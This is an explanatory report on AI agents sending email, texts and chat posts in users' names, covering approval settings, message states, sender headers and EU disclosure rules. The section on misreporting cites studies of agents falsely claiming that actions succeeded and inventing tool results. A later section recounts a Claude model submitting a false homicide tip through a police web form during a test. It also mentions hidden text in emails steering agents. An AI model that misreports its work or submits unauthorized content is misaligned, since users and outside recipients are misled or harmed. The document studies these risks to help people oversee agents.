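# Showing users the email and messages an AI agent sent on their behalf

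## How AI agents come to send messages in a person's name

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions through tools connected to a person's accounts. A chatbot without such tools can only produce text, which the person must paste into an email. An agent with access to the mailbox can also send the email, and during 2026 the makers of the best-known assistants added this ability. OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users send email through Gmail and Outlook in June, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. Anthropic let its assistant Claude send email through Outlook in July and Gmail in August, according to its *Release notes*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had described its Gmail link as read-only.

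The agent sends these messages from the account of the user, the person in whose name it writes. Recipients include the addressee, anyone copied in and everyone in a shared channel. Users don't always read a message before the agent sends it. Those who haven't need another way to find out what the agent wrote and promised, and who received it.

### One request, step by step

When a user types "reply to the supplier", the agent can act because the user has already set up a connector, which lets an agent read from or write to an account such as Gmail, Outlook or Slack. To set one up, the user usually signs in to the mail provider once and agrees to a list of permissions. From then on, the agent can access roughly what the user can. Google, for example, explains that agents connecting through its own servers inherit the user's permissions.

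The connector gives the agent a set of tools, each for one operation, such as searching the mailbox, reading a thread or creating a draft. The agent searches for the supplier, reads the thread and writes an answer. Then it calls the send tool. Glama's *send gmail message*, a listing for one such tool, includes fields for the recipient's address, the subject, the body, optional cc and bcc addresses, the user's own address, and identifiers that attach the reply to an existing thread. The model fills in all of them. If the supplier has two people on the thread, or the mailbox holds two suppliers, the model picks the address, and the tool will accept the wrong one. Gmail then sends the message from the user's account, and the tool returns a confirmation with the sent message's ID.

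Once the form is complete, the app that runs the agent can hold the call back from the mail system and show an approval prompt, which the user must accept before the message goes out. Graham Barlow of TechRadar described one in ChatGPT. It showed a description of the action the app was about to take and two buttons, Allow and Deny. Barlow clicked "Details" to read the exact email, then clicked Allow, and the message arrived seconds later. A user in a hurry could have read only the description and approved the email without seeing its full text.

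A user can also grant standing approval, a setting that lets the agent send later messages without prompting the user.

Some connectors have no send tool. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), published on November 24, opened the company's own servers for agents to all developers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and have built-in user confirmations and audit logging. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, went through the Gmail server's tool list and found that it can search and read email and create drafts, but that Google reserves the tools for sending, replying and forwarding for partners. The Google Chat server does send messages. From February 1, 2027, Google's terms will require agents to use these servers. The Information's *Google Tightens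 Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that this change angered business customers and developers. An independent developer's agent may therefore have to leave a draft for the user to send, while a large vendor's agent can send the same reply itself.

### What the main products allowed in late 2026

The major assistants all asked before sending a message unless someone had changed a setting. They differed in who could change it and in how much one change allowed the assistant to send without asking.

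Claude's Gmail connector can send, reply to and forward email. By default, the user must approve each of these actions, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. On the Team and Enterprise plans, the owners of the organization's account decide whether members can turn off the approval prompts. Owners can also set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, Anthropic suggests they could let Claude search and summarize email but not send it, and individual members cannot override this restriction.

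Press coverage in August was more alarming. 9to5Google ran the headline *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, and Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* described Claude going straight from request to sent email. Both accounts are accurate for a user who has switched approval off. Engadget advised keeping the default setting, and 9to5Google noted that the user still has to ask for the reply. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, "You control when it needs your approval."

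ChatGPT has more settings, and their effect on email is harder to predict. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- **Always ask**: a prompt before ChatGPT reads anything from the connected app or changes anything in it.
- **Allow read actions**: a prompt only before changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions**: no prompt for actions that ChatGPT rates as low-risk; riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
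- **Allow all actions**: no further prompts for any supported action.

OpenAI lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may need additional review, so an email will probably still trigger a prompt under the third level. Users can choose the fourth level only in the settings of a single app or connected account, not in the account-wide menu. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* warns that this level carries elevated risk.

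Users can sometimes give standing approval on the approval card itself, by choosing "Always allow" instead of "Deny" or "Allow once". OpenAI doesn't offer that option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that require additional safety review. Sending email may or may not be one of those actions, so a user can't tell from the settings page alone whether the next email will produce a card. Two Gmail accounts connected to the same ChatGPT account can also have different settings.

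On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac read, search and send iMessage, SMS and RCS texts through Apple's Messages app. OpenAI's suggested uses include checking the user's calendar and replying to a friend with a few free times for dinner, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) describes the permissions. By default, the user approves both the text and its recipients. The user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option skips the prompt for that conversation from then on, and OpenAI warns that this removes the final review. To revoke it, the user opens Settings, then Computer use, selects Manage next to Messages, and removes the chat from the "Always allowed to send" list.

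The plugin also shipped with a known issue. If a task runs with "Full access", or with approval prompts otherwise disabled, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs before sending. The text then probably won't be sent, even though users expect everything to go through unattended with prompts off. OpenAI's workaround is to switch the task to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me". A user checking on an agent should therefore look for messages it failed to send as well as ones it shouldn't have sent.

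The person installing the plugin has to grant it several Mac permissions, including full disk access, but Sataua (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that nobody asks the other people in the chats for their consent.

Google's agent, Gemini Spark, runs on Google's servers and keeps working when the user's laptop is closed or phone is locked. Google said in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) that it had designed the agent to ask before "high-stakes actions", such as spending money or sending emails. Google makes the same promise about "sending communications" on its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, but also calls the product experimental and says its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. It describes the user's active supervision as the most important safeguard.

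Spark Mail, an email app unrelated to Gemini Spark, enforces limits on agents in the app itself. It works with agents from other companies, and the user picks one of four access levels for each account or shared inbox. "Off" gives agents no access. "Read" lets them read email, contacts and calendar. "Triage" lets them write drafts and organize mail. "Send" lets them send and schedule email and manage the calendar. If an account is set to "Triage" and an agent tries to send an email, the app blocks it, whatever instructions the agent has received. This limit is firmer than an agent's disposition to ask, because it holds even when the agent has misunderstood the user. Google's phrase "designed to ask" doesn't make clear which kind of limit Gemini Spark has.

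### Why approval beforehand does not settle the matter

Spark argues for skipping the prompt because a capable agent otherwise leaves its user with a queue of nearly finished work to click through one item at a time, and because for many replies the user already made the decision when writing the instruction. This is persuasive for an instruction such as "tell her yes, Thursday at ten", where the user has fixed both the recipient and the content. It is much weaker for Spark's own example, in which the user asks the agent to reply to everyone still waiting from last week, because the agent has to work out who is waiting and what to tell them.

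Standing approvals widen the gap because users grant them based on past messages, but they apply to future ones. Someone who picks "Always allow sending to this chat" after three harmless texts about dinner has also approved whatever the agent sends to that chat next month. Some standing approvals cover more than one conversation. When Claude works in a Slack channel, a single click on "Allow" starts what Anthropic calls auto mode. Claude then acts with the user's permissions and under their name, using their connectors as the task requires and checking back only before posting something that looks sensitive. Agents that operate a web browser raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes an option to "Always allow actions on this site", which covers a whole website rather than one kind of action.

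Agents can run scheduled tasks while the user is away. Since July 2026 Claude has been able to do this with none of the user's devices online, according to Anthropic. ChatGPT can start a task whenever a new Gmail message or Slack post arrives, and if the task reaches an action that requires approval, it pauses until the user reviews it. The pause is safe, but a supplier who writes at two in the morning gets no answer until the user wakes up and approves it, which is a strong reason to grant a standing approval. After that, nobody sees the reply before the supplier does. Google tells Gemini Spark users that they may not be able to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks at all. Google's *Require approval for flows* explains that administrators of Workspace Studio, its tool for automated workflows, can require a user's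 approval for steps that send data outside the organization.

Even when a prompt appears, a click on it doesn't prove that anyone read the message. The ChatGPT dialog that Barlow described did not require him to open the details first, and a person who approves thirty messages a day has good reason to stop opening them. Text hidden in an incoming email can also cause an agent to send something that neither the user nor the agent's maker intended. Google and Engadget both describe this risk.

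Users therefore need a way to look back at what an agent sent, but the products keep this information in different places. An agent's emails may be in Gmail or Outlook, its texts in Messages and its posts in Slack. Gemini Spark, which can run up to 15 tasks at once, organizes its activity by task and gives each one a panel showing progress, files and schedules. A record of sent messages, meaning a complete list of what the agent sent across every channel it can use, would bring all this together. Few people would read the full list every day, so a digest would give them a shorter view of the record to review periodically.

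Three kinds of fault give users the most reason to check the messages an agent has sent. A message can go to the wrong recipient, as when a reply meant for one supplier, including prices, goes to that supplier's competitor. It can have the wrong tone, giving the right person the right facts in a way the user never would. Or it can contain an unauthorized commitment, which promises, accepts, offers or concedes something the user never agreed to, such as a delivery date or a discount.

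## Draft, queued, sent: what state a message is in and where its copy is kept

When an agent reports that it has replied to a supplier, the reply could be saved in the user's Drafts folder, queued to send later, delivered to the supplier's mailbox, or bounced. The user needs to know which, because they can still edit a draft, may be able to cancel a queued message, and would need to send a follow-up to correct a delivered one.

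*The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019) sets out most of these states precisely. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published it as RFC 8621. Gmail and Outlook have their own interfaces, but the standard's distinctions are useful for any email service.

### The states and the steps between them

JMAP separates an email (the text with its addresses and attachments) from its submission, which is a request to deliver that email to a list of recipients. A draft is an email that nobody has submitted. Each submission has an "undoStatus" field with one of three values. "Pending" means it may still be possible to cancel the submission. "Final" means the server has passed the message to at least one recipient and can't take it back. "Canceled" means no recipient will get it.

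With approval added at the start and delivery at the end, a message can go through these states:

| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone has saved the message, but nobody has told the mail system to send it | The user approves, edits or deletes it |
| Approved | The user has agreed to this exact text, with these recipients and attachments | The agent submits it; an edit makes it a draft again |
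| Queued | The agent has submitted the message, and the user can still cancel it | The user cancels it, or the system sends it |
| Sent | The mail system has passed the message to at least one recipient's system | Each recipient's copy arrives or bounces |
| Delivered | The message has reached this recipient's mailbox | The recipient opens it, or doesn't |
| Bounced | Delivery to this recipient has failed permanently | The user corrects the address and sends a new message |
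| Read | The recipient's system reports that it displayed the message | The recipient replies, or doesn't |

Many messages skip some of these states. An agent with standing approval goes straight from writing to submitting, and some send tools never save a draft. Unlike the other states, approval exists only in the app that runs the agent. JMAP has no field for it, so a user can't tell from the mailbox alone which messages they approved.

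On a system that can't cancel messages, the undoStatus field is "final" from the start, even if the message is still waiting in the server's own queue. A system that can cancel them may leave the field at "pending" after the message has gone. The reliable test is to try cancelling the message. If the server accepts the change to "canceled", no recipient has received it. How long the user has to cancel depends on the service.

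### Creating a draft and sending it are separate operations

Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that a program using Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Outlook mailboxes, can either create a draft and then send it or send a message directly. In Microsoft's example of a direct send, the server returns "202 Accepted", a standard web code meaning that it has accepted the request but may not have finished processing it. If the account lacks permission, the server returns "403 Forbidden" with an explanation. An agent that receives a 202 can tell the user that Outlook accepted the message, but not yet that the recipient received it.

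Gmail's interface also has separate operations for creating a draft, sending a saved draft and sending a new message, so Google can withhold the sending tools from most developers' agents.

Filing a copy in the Sent folder can be a separate step from sending the message. In the standard's example, the mail program submits a draft and asks the server to remove the draft flag and move the email from Drafts to Sent if the submission succeeds. A program that left out this request would send the message but leave its copy in Drafts. A program with permission to add email to the Sent folder could also put a message there that it never submitted. A copy in either folder is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of the message's state.

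### Four hard cases

If an agent changes a message after the user approves it, for example by correcting a price or copying in a colleague, the message becomes a draft again because the user approved a different version. The mail server can't detect this, so the agent's app has to keep the approved version and compare it with what the agent is about to submit, including the recipients and attachments. Errors are less likely after submission because JMAP doesn't allow anyone to change which email a submission refers to or the addresses it goes to.

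A message scheduled for Monday at nine is queued as soon as the agent submits it to the mail system with that release time. To stop it, the user has to cancel the submission. Deleting the email or the record of the submission doesn't stop the message, and may remove the evidence that it was sent. If the agent has instead set itself a task to send the message on Monday, no submission exists yet, and the user has to stop the task.

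A message sent to three people can also bounce for one of them. It still counts as sent, and its undoStatus is "final". Another field gives each recipient a delivery status of "queued", "yes", "no" or "unknown". A colleague on the same server might have "yes", a mistyped address "no" and an outside supplier "unknown". The standard warns against treating a successful handover to an outside server as proof that the message reached the mailbox, so "unknown" may be the most accurate status for many outside recipients. Some servers don't support this field. Others may keep bounce notices out of the inbox and attach them to the submission, where a user would see them only if the mail program displays them.

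It is even harder to establish whether the recipient has read a message. The field for this has only two values, "yes" and "unknown", and "yes" means that the recipient's system reported displaying the message. The recipient may not have noticed or understood it.

An agent may report that it sent a message when only a draft exists, or report a failure when the message has gone out. The agent's report is only text the model wrote, so the message's state is whatever the mail system shows. Researchers have measured how often such reports are wrong.

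### How often agents misreport what they did

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents told simulated customers with what the agents had changed in a database. Models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, handled 9,876 customer-service requests and failed at 1,730. In 616 of the failures (36%, or about 6% of all requests), the agent told the customer it had completed the action. This share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which often reasoned that the action must have worked instead of checking. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

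The results also varied with who could check the outcome. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the data, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of failures, respectively. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result, the figure was 3%. Advani doesn't claim that checking caused the difference, since only the telecom tasks allowed it.

A second test used older models, such as GPT-4o, with personal apps including email and calendars. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent had recorded a verdict on its own work, that verdict was "success". Both tests used simulated services, and neither measured email sending separately.

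Reports from users suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had reported an action it never took. In another 204, it had misdescribed its own tools. For example, one agent told a user that it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because people post only about failures they notice, and several of the largest forums searched were about coding.

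Agents can make false reports when a tool fails without clearly signalling it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a failure, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response plainly signalled the failure, the agents reported it honestly. The experiments concerned missing values rather than unsent messages, but the remedy should carry over, so a send tool should return an explicit error when it fails. A model can also make up the tool's response. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a run in which the model generated the line "The tool has completed" instead of waiting for a result.

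The reverse error is more likely to annoy the supplier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examined cases in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or a timeout. An agent that then retries may send the same email twice. The proposed fix is to check whether the action succeeded before retrying, which for email would mean looking for the message in the mail system.

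Asking another AI model to review the agent's work is a weaker safeguard than checking the mailbox. Advani tried five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to accept confident closing language as a sign that the agent had finished. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) had more success with a judge that compared an agent's claims with its tool calls. In one case, the judge caught an agent that wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, when its tool call included no attachment. A user reading only the email's text would have missed the error.

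### Why the Sent folder can be incomplete

If an agent signs in as the user and sends from the user's mailbox, the user's Sent folder will usually contain a copy. Copies are more likely to be missing from that folder when the agent has its own account and acts as a delegate, a person or program allowed to use someone else's mailbox.

Microsoft's *Automatically save sent items in delegator's mailbox in Exchange Online* explains that, by default, this mail service for organizations stores a delegate's messages only in the delegate's Sent Items folder. In Microsoft's example, an assistant named Rob copies each message by hand into his manager Mary's folder until the IT department changes the setting. One setting covers messages that show only Mary's name, and another covers messages that show both names. If an agent replaced Rob and nobody had changed the relevant setting, Mary would find none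 of the agent's messages in her Sent Items folder.

Microsoft says that changing the settings puts a copy in both folders. According to michev.info's *No copy of the sent item is preserved*, the settings guarantee only the copy in Mary's folder. Whether Rob's folder also gets one depends on how he opened her mailbox in his mail program. If he opened it directly as an additional account, the only copy is in her folder.

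When a program sends email through Microsoft Graph, the copy goes to either the sending account or the mailbox owner, depending on which one the program specifies in its request. If an agent's developer sets "saveToSentItems" to false, the service saves no copy in the Sent folder unless an administrator has set the owner's mailbox to keep one.

Organizations can use other records to find a message that is missing from the folder where the user looked. Exchange administrators can search an audit log for messages that one account sent as another, and they can run a message trace to see how the mail system handled a particular message. A private user of a consumer mailbox normally can't run these searches.

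Slack posts, text messages and web forms do not go through the mailbox. Text entered in a web form goes to the website's operator, and the sender may have no copy unless the site emails a confirmation.

### A police tip that went unnoticed for two months

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model was in a test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

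According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

Neither Anthropic nor the police noticed the tip at first. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, Fortune reported. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

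Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the cases' real-world impact as minimal. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

No Sent folder would have contained the tip. The evidence was in the website's records, which an ordinary user can't search, and in the log of the agent's actions, which Anthropic had but didn't act on for ten weeks. The model wasn't acting for a user, so the tip didn't go out in anyone's name, but a personal agent that fills in web forms would leave evidence in the same kinds of places. A complete log is of little use until someone reviews it or an alert flags the entry.

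### Which source to trust for which fact

No single source covers everything a user may want to know about a message. An app that displays an agent's messages should take each fact from the system best placed to establish it:

| Fact | Best source | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approved | The copy that the agent's app saved at approval | The mail system has no record of approval |
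| Whether the message has gone out | The mail service's submission status or message trace | A copy in Sent is weaker evidence, and the agent's own report weaker still |
| Who it went to | The address list in the submission | The visible "To" line may leave people out |
| What it contained | The copy held by the mail or chat service, with its attachments | The text may mention an attachment that isn't there |
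| Whether it arrived | The delivery status for each recipient | The status is often unknown for outside addresses |
| Whether the recipient read it | A reply | A read receipt shows only that a system displayed the message |
| What the agent entered in a web form | The app's log of the agent's actions, with the site's confirmation page | The mailbox may contain no trace |

The app should collect these facts promptly, since JMAP allows servers to delete a submission record at any time after sending the message. If the agent reports "sent" but the mail system has only a draft, the app should show the message as a draft. If the app can't reach the mail system, it should label the message's state unknown and have the agent check before trying to send again.

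## What the sender line says: "on behalf of", "send as" and an agent's own address

Email has one field for the author of a message and another for whoever sent it. Most people write and send their own mail, so mail programs usually show a single name. When an agent answers a supplier from Mary's account, the supplier normally sees only Mary's name. A second name appears only if the agent signed in with a different account and used a permission that shows both names.

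### Author and transmitter

An email's From field identifies the author, and the optional Sender field identifies whoever transmitted the message. RFC 822, the 1982 email standard, defined Sender as the identity of the "AGENT (person, system or process)" that sends the message, so the transmitter could be software (*SENDER / RESENT-SENDER*, Connected: Internet Encyclopedia). The standard strongly recommended that the Sender field of a program's mail also name the human responsible for the program, on the grounds that programs cannot be held accountable.

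The current standard, RFC 5322, dates from 2008, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has since approved a revision of it, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action*. Resnick (2024), in *Internet Message Format*, a draft of that revision, illustrates the two fields with a secretary who sends a message for another person. If Rob sends a letter that Mary wrote, the headers look like this:

```
From: Mary Jones <mary@example.com>
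Sender: Rob Lee <rob@example.com>
To: orders@supplier.example
```

If Mary sends the letter herself, her mail program should leave the Sender field out.

An agent fits this scheme awkwardly because it often writes the message as well as sending it. Resnick defines the author as the person or system "responsible for the writing" of the message. That could be Mary, who asked for the reply and is responsible for it, or the agent, which chose every word. If the agent is the author, Mary's address shouldn't be in the From field, because Resnick reserves that field for the author's addresses. Mail services can't enforce this rule because they can't tell who wrote the text.

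The From field has also drifted from its original meaning. Crocker (2021), in *Email Author Header Field*, explains that when a message has no Sender field, From has to identify both the author and the transmitter. This caused little trouble until mail services introduced strict checks on the From address. Mailing lists forward other people's messages, which can fail those checks, so many lists began to put their own address in the field:

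```
From: Example User via Example List <listname@list.example.org>
```

The recipient's software then treats the message as coming from a different author. Crocker's RFC 9057 proposes an experimental Author field to preserve the original name. The field wouldn't help a recipient identify an agent, because the author's mail program is only allowed to copy the From address into it. A message from Mary's account would list Mary in both fields.

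### What the recipient and the user see

Outlook has two permissions for sending from someone else's mailbox. Under "send on behalf", the recipient sees the delegate's name, then "on behalf of", then the mailbox owner's name, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Send As Behavior in Exchange 2007*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Send as or Send on-behalf of another account*, last updated in January 2026, describes the same format in current versions of Outlook. Under "send as", the recipient sees only the owner's name.

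The program that sends the message doesn't choose between the two. Microsoft explains that a program using Microsoft Graph fills in the From address, and Graph then sets the Sender according to the permission that the signed-in account holds. Mary can grant "send on behalf" for her own mailbox, but only an administrator can grant "send as". An agent with its own account and the "send on behalf" permission should therefore produce a message like this, even if its developer would rather not show the second name:

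```
From: Mary Jones <mary@example.com>
Sender: Mary's Agent <agent@example.com>
```

Most personal agents instead use connectors that sign in as the user, so the mail service has only one account to show as the sender. To the supplier, the result looks the same as "send as", though no delegate is involved. An administrator can also let a program send mail as anyone in the organization through that person's mailbox. An agent could then write in an employee's name even if she never set up a connector.

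In Gmail, an account owner can invite another person, called a delegate, to read and answer mail. Recipients normally see the owner's name followed by "sent by" and the delegate's address, but a setting can limit this to the owner's address. The "sent by" label depends on the delegate using a separate account, so it doesn't appear when an agent sends mail through the owner's own sign-in.

An agent can also have its own mailbox and write under its own address:

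```
From: Purchasing Agent <purchasing-agent@example.com>
Reply-To: Mary Jones <mary@example.com>
```

Without the Reply-To line, replies go by default to the From address, so the supplier's objection to a price would arrive in the agent's mailbox, where Mary may never look.

| Arrangement | What the recipient sees | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Connector signed in as the user | The user's name | A sent message that looks like the user's own |
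| Send on behalf | The agent's name "on behalf of" the user's | Both names, on any copy that reaches the user's mailbox |
| Send as | The user's name | The user's name on any copy; an administrator can look up the real sender |
| Gmail delegation | The user's name and "sent by" the delegate, unless a setting hides it | A sent copy, normally with the same label |
| Agent's own mailbox | The agent's name and address | Nothing in the user's own Sent folder |

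Other settings, described in the previous section, determine where the sent copy goes. Users who are unsure what recipients see can have the agent send a message to another address they own and read it there. The University of Wisconsin–Madison recommends sending a similar test message to check permissions.

### Why an agent acting "on behalf of" a user may not show those words

Software companies use "on behalf of" for a way of logging in as well as for a label on an email, and the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing agents inside organizations, uses the phrase in the login sense. In a preview version from May 2026, Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to get access:

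- **Acting on behalf of a user**: the agent borrows the user's access for the duration of a request.
- **Acting as an application**: the agent has a fixed set of permissions of its own.
- **Acting with its own user identity**: the agent has a lasting account, much like an employee's, and its access grows as people share things with it.

Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes the On-Behalf-Of (OBO) flow. The agent receives a token, a temporary digital pass that the login system issued for the user, and exchanges it for one that lets the agent act "as if the user" were acting. When the agent then sends an email through Outlook, the request comes from Mary's account and uses Mary's mailbox. The From and Sender values are both Mary's, so Outlook has no second name to put after "on behalf of". Microsoft recommends the flow partly for its auditing, and the login system's records may show that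 an agent was involved, but the supplier never sees them.

An agent with its own user identity is easier to recognize. It can have a mailbox and an address, appear in the organization chart, and answer when colleagues mention it in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. The organization's directory marks the account as an agent's, but an outside supplier can't normally consult that directory. The supplier could mistake an agent called "Alex Morgan" for a member of staff unless its name or messages identify it as an agent.

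Giving an agent its own identity also creates a risk of leaks that borrowed access mostly avoids. Microsoft warns that such an agent may draw on everything it can access when it answers, including material that some people in the conversation aren't allowed to see. If one colleague forwards it a confidential price list, it might later use the list in a reply to someone else. For its own sales agent, Microsoft filters out unrelated or sensitive deals before the model writes to a customer, but it doesn't enforce this kind of filtering on other companies' agents. The agent's own mailbox therefore isn't always the safer choice, even though its sender line is accurate.

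### Slack and Teams

Chat services have no standard equivalent of email's Sender field. A post usually shows one name, either a person's or an app's, depending on how the agent connected.

The Slack connector for AI tools can send and schedule messages in any type of conversation. Slack tells customers that outside assistants such as Claude and Perplexity can use it to take actions "on your behalf". As with Microsoft's login flow, the phrase describes whose permission the assistant uses and doesn't establish that colleagues will see a label. Scalekit, a company that sells login tools for agents, says messages sent through this connector are attributed to the Slack user who authorized the agent. It says Slack's older programming interface posts under a bot's identity by default. If both descriptions are accurate for a given workspace, messages from two agents doing the same job could look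 quite different to people reading the channel.

Colleagues can identify Claude more easily when someone mentions it by name in a Slack thread. According to Anthropic, Claude then replies in the thread, where everyone with access can read the answer, and the user can delete Claude's message if it shares something by mistake. This applies only to replies Claude posts as itself, not to anything it posts through a user's connector.

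In Teams, an agent with its own Agent 365 identity takes part under that identity. An agent using the On-Behalf-Of flow acts as the user, so its posts would presumably appear under the user's name. Microsoft describes how agent identities are marked in the directory but doesn't mention a separate label on each message. Readers can check either service by having the agent post in a test channel and asking a colleague what name and markings appear.

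### What "p.p." tells the reader of a letter

Offices marked letters signed on someone else's behalf long before email. In British practice, an assistant who signs a letter for a manager writes "p.p." beside the signature, so the reader knows the manager didn't sign personally. The abbreviation is short for the Latin *per procurationem*, "through the agency of".

For some documents, English law gives the label a definite effect. Under section 25 of the UK's Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a signature "by procuration" gives notice that the agent has only limited authority to sign. The signature binds the principal, the person for whom the agent signs, only if the agent stayed within the actual limits of that authority. Someone who accepts a check signed this way therefore has reason to ask what the agent's instructions were.

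The section covers bills of exchange, checks and promissory notes, so it doesn't apply when an agent emails a supplier to accept a price. But it shows how a label can shift the burden of checking. Without a label, the supplier sees only Mary's name and may reasonably take the acceptance as hers, which is a matter for the law of apparent authority. A label gives the supplier a reason to confirm an unusual discount before relying on it.

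Outlook's "on behalf of" gives weaker notice than "p.p." does under the 1882 Act. The same words appear whether Rob is passing on a letter Mary dictated or has written one without consulting her, and they don't show what Mary allowed him to decide. A more useful line in an agent's email might read: "Mary's AI agent sent this. Mary confirms all prices and dates herself." The recipient would then know to check any prices and dates with Mary.

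### Arguments for and against telling recipients

Disclosure matters mainly because recipients would act differently if they knew an agent wrote the message. A supplier who knows this can ask Mary to confirm an important point, hold back a confidential remark, or treat an odd phrase as a software error rather than an insult. The supplier also never agreed to deal with an agent and can't switch it off, as Mary can, but is still exposed to some of the harm from its mistakes.

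Disclosure makes less sense when the user has decided everything that matters. If Mary tells her agent to write "yes, Thursday at ten" and reads the message before it goes out, it is hers in every respect the recipient cares about. A label could mislead the recipient by suggesting that she hadn't seen it. An AI label on a condolence note may also offend or hurt the reader, even if Mary chose each sentence, although one could argue that this reaction is exactly why the reader would want to know.

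If every email from a company begins with the same label, people may also stop reading it. Crocker knows of no evidence that false author information in a message's header, as opposed to deceptive content in the message, directly changes how people behave. His remark concerns deception rather than honest labels, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that names have no effect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a small change to the sender line would make recipients more careful.

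Labeling an agent's messages warns recipients to be careful, but it also lets an attacker know that software will read the reply, where the attacker can hide instructions. Omitting the label offers only modest protection, because an attacker can send such instructions to many mailboxes and wait to see which respond.

The argument for a label is stronger the more the agent decided alone. It is strongest when an agent sends under standing approval, because the recipient is the first person who can catch an error, and weakest when the user read the full message and approved it.

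### The EU's disclosure rules

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers are the organizations that develop such systems, or have them developed, and offer them under their own name. They don't have to give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Otherwise the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

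This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, but left the main transparency duties in force.

The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out in a commentary on the European Commission's draft guidelines. The final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address agents directly, and count managing correspondence and negotiating contracts among the tasks that bring an agent under the rule. An agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will encounter people should build it to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines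 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission exempts AI text when humans, as the main people in the conversation, have "properly reviewed and sent" it. An email that an agent drafts and the user reads and sends would be exempt. An email the agent sends under standing approval wouldn't be, because the possibility of human review isn't enough. Emails sent after an approval prompt are harder to classify, because the agent sends them and the user can approve one without opening it.

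The Commission accepts an AI label at the top of an email as one form of notice. A vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough by itself, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions or a mark the recipient can't perceive. One prominent notice before the first interaction with a person is usually enough, partly because the Commission worries that people will stop noticing banners. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or complaints handling. An agent must also disclose what it is if someone asks.

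None of this requires changing the From field, because an agent can keep writing from Mary's address and put the label in the body of the message.

The provider, not Mary, must give this notice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. Professional users do count, but their duties under Article 50 concern emotion recognition, biometric categorization, deepfakes and certain published texts, so an ordinary business email wouldn't normally trigger them. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU if people use their system's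 output in the EU.

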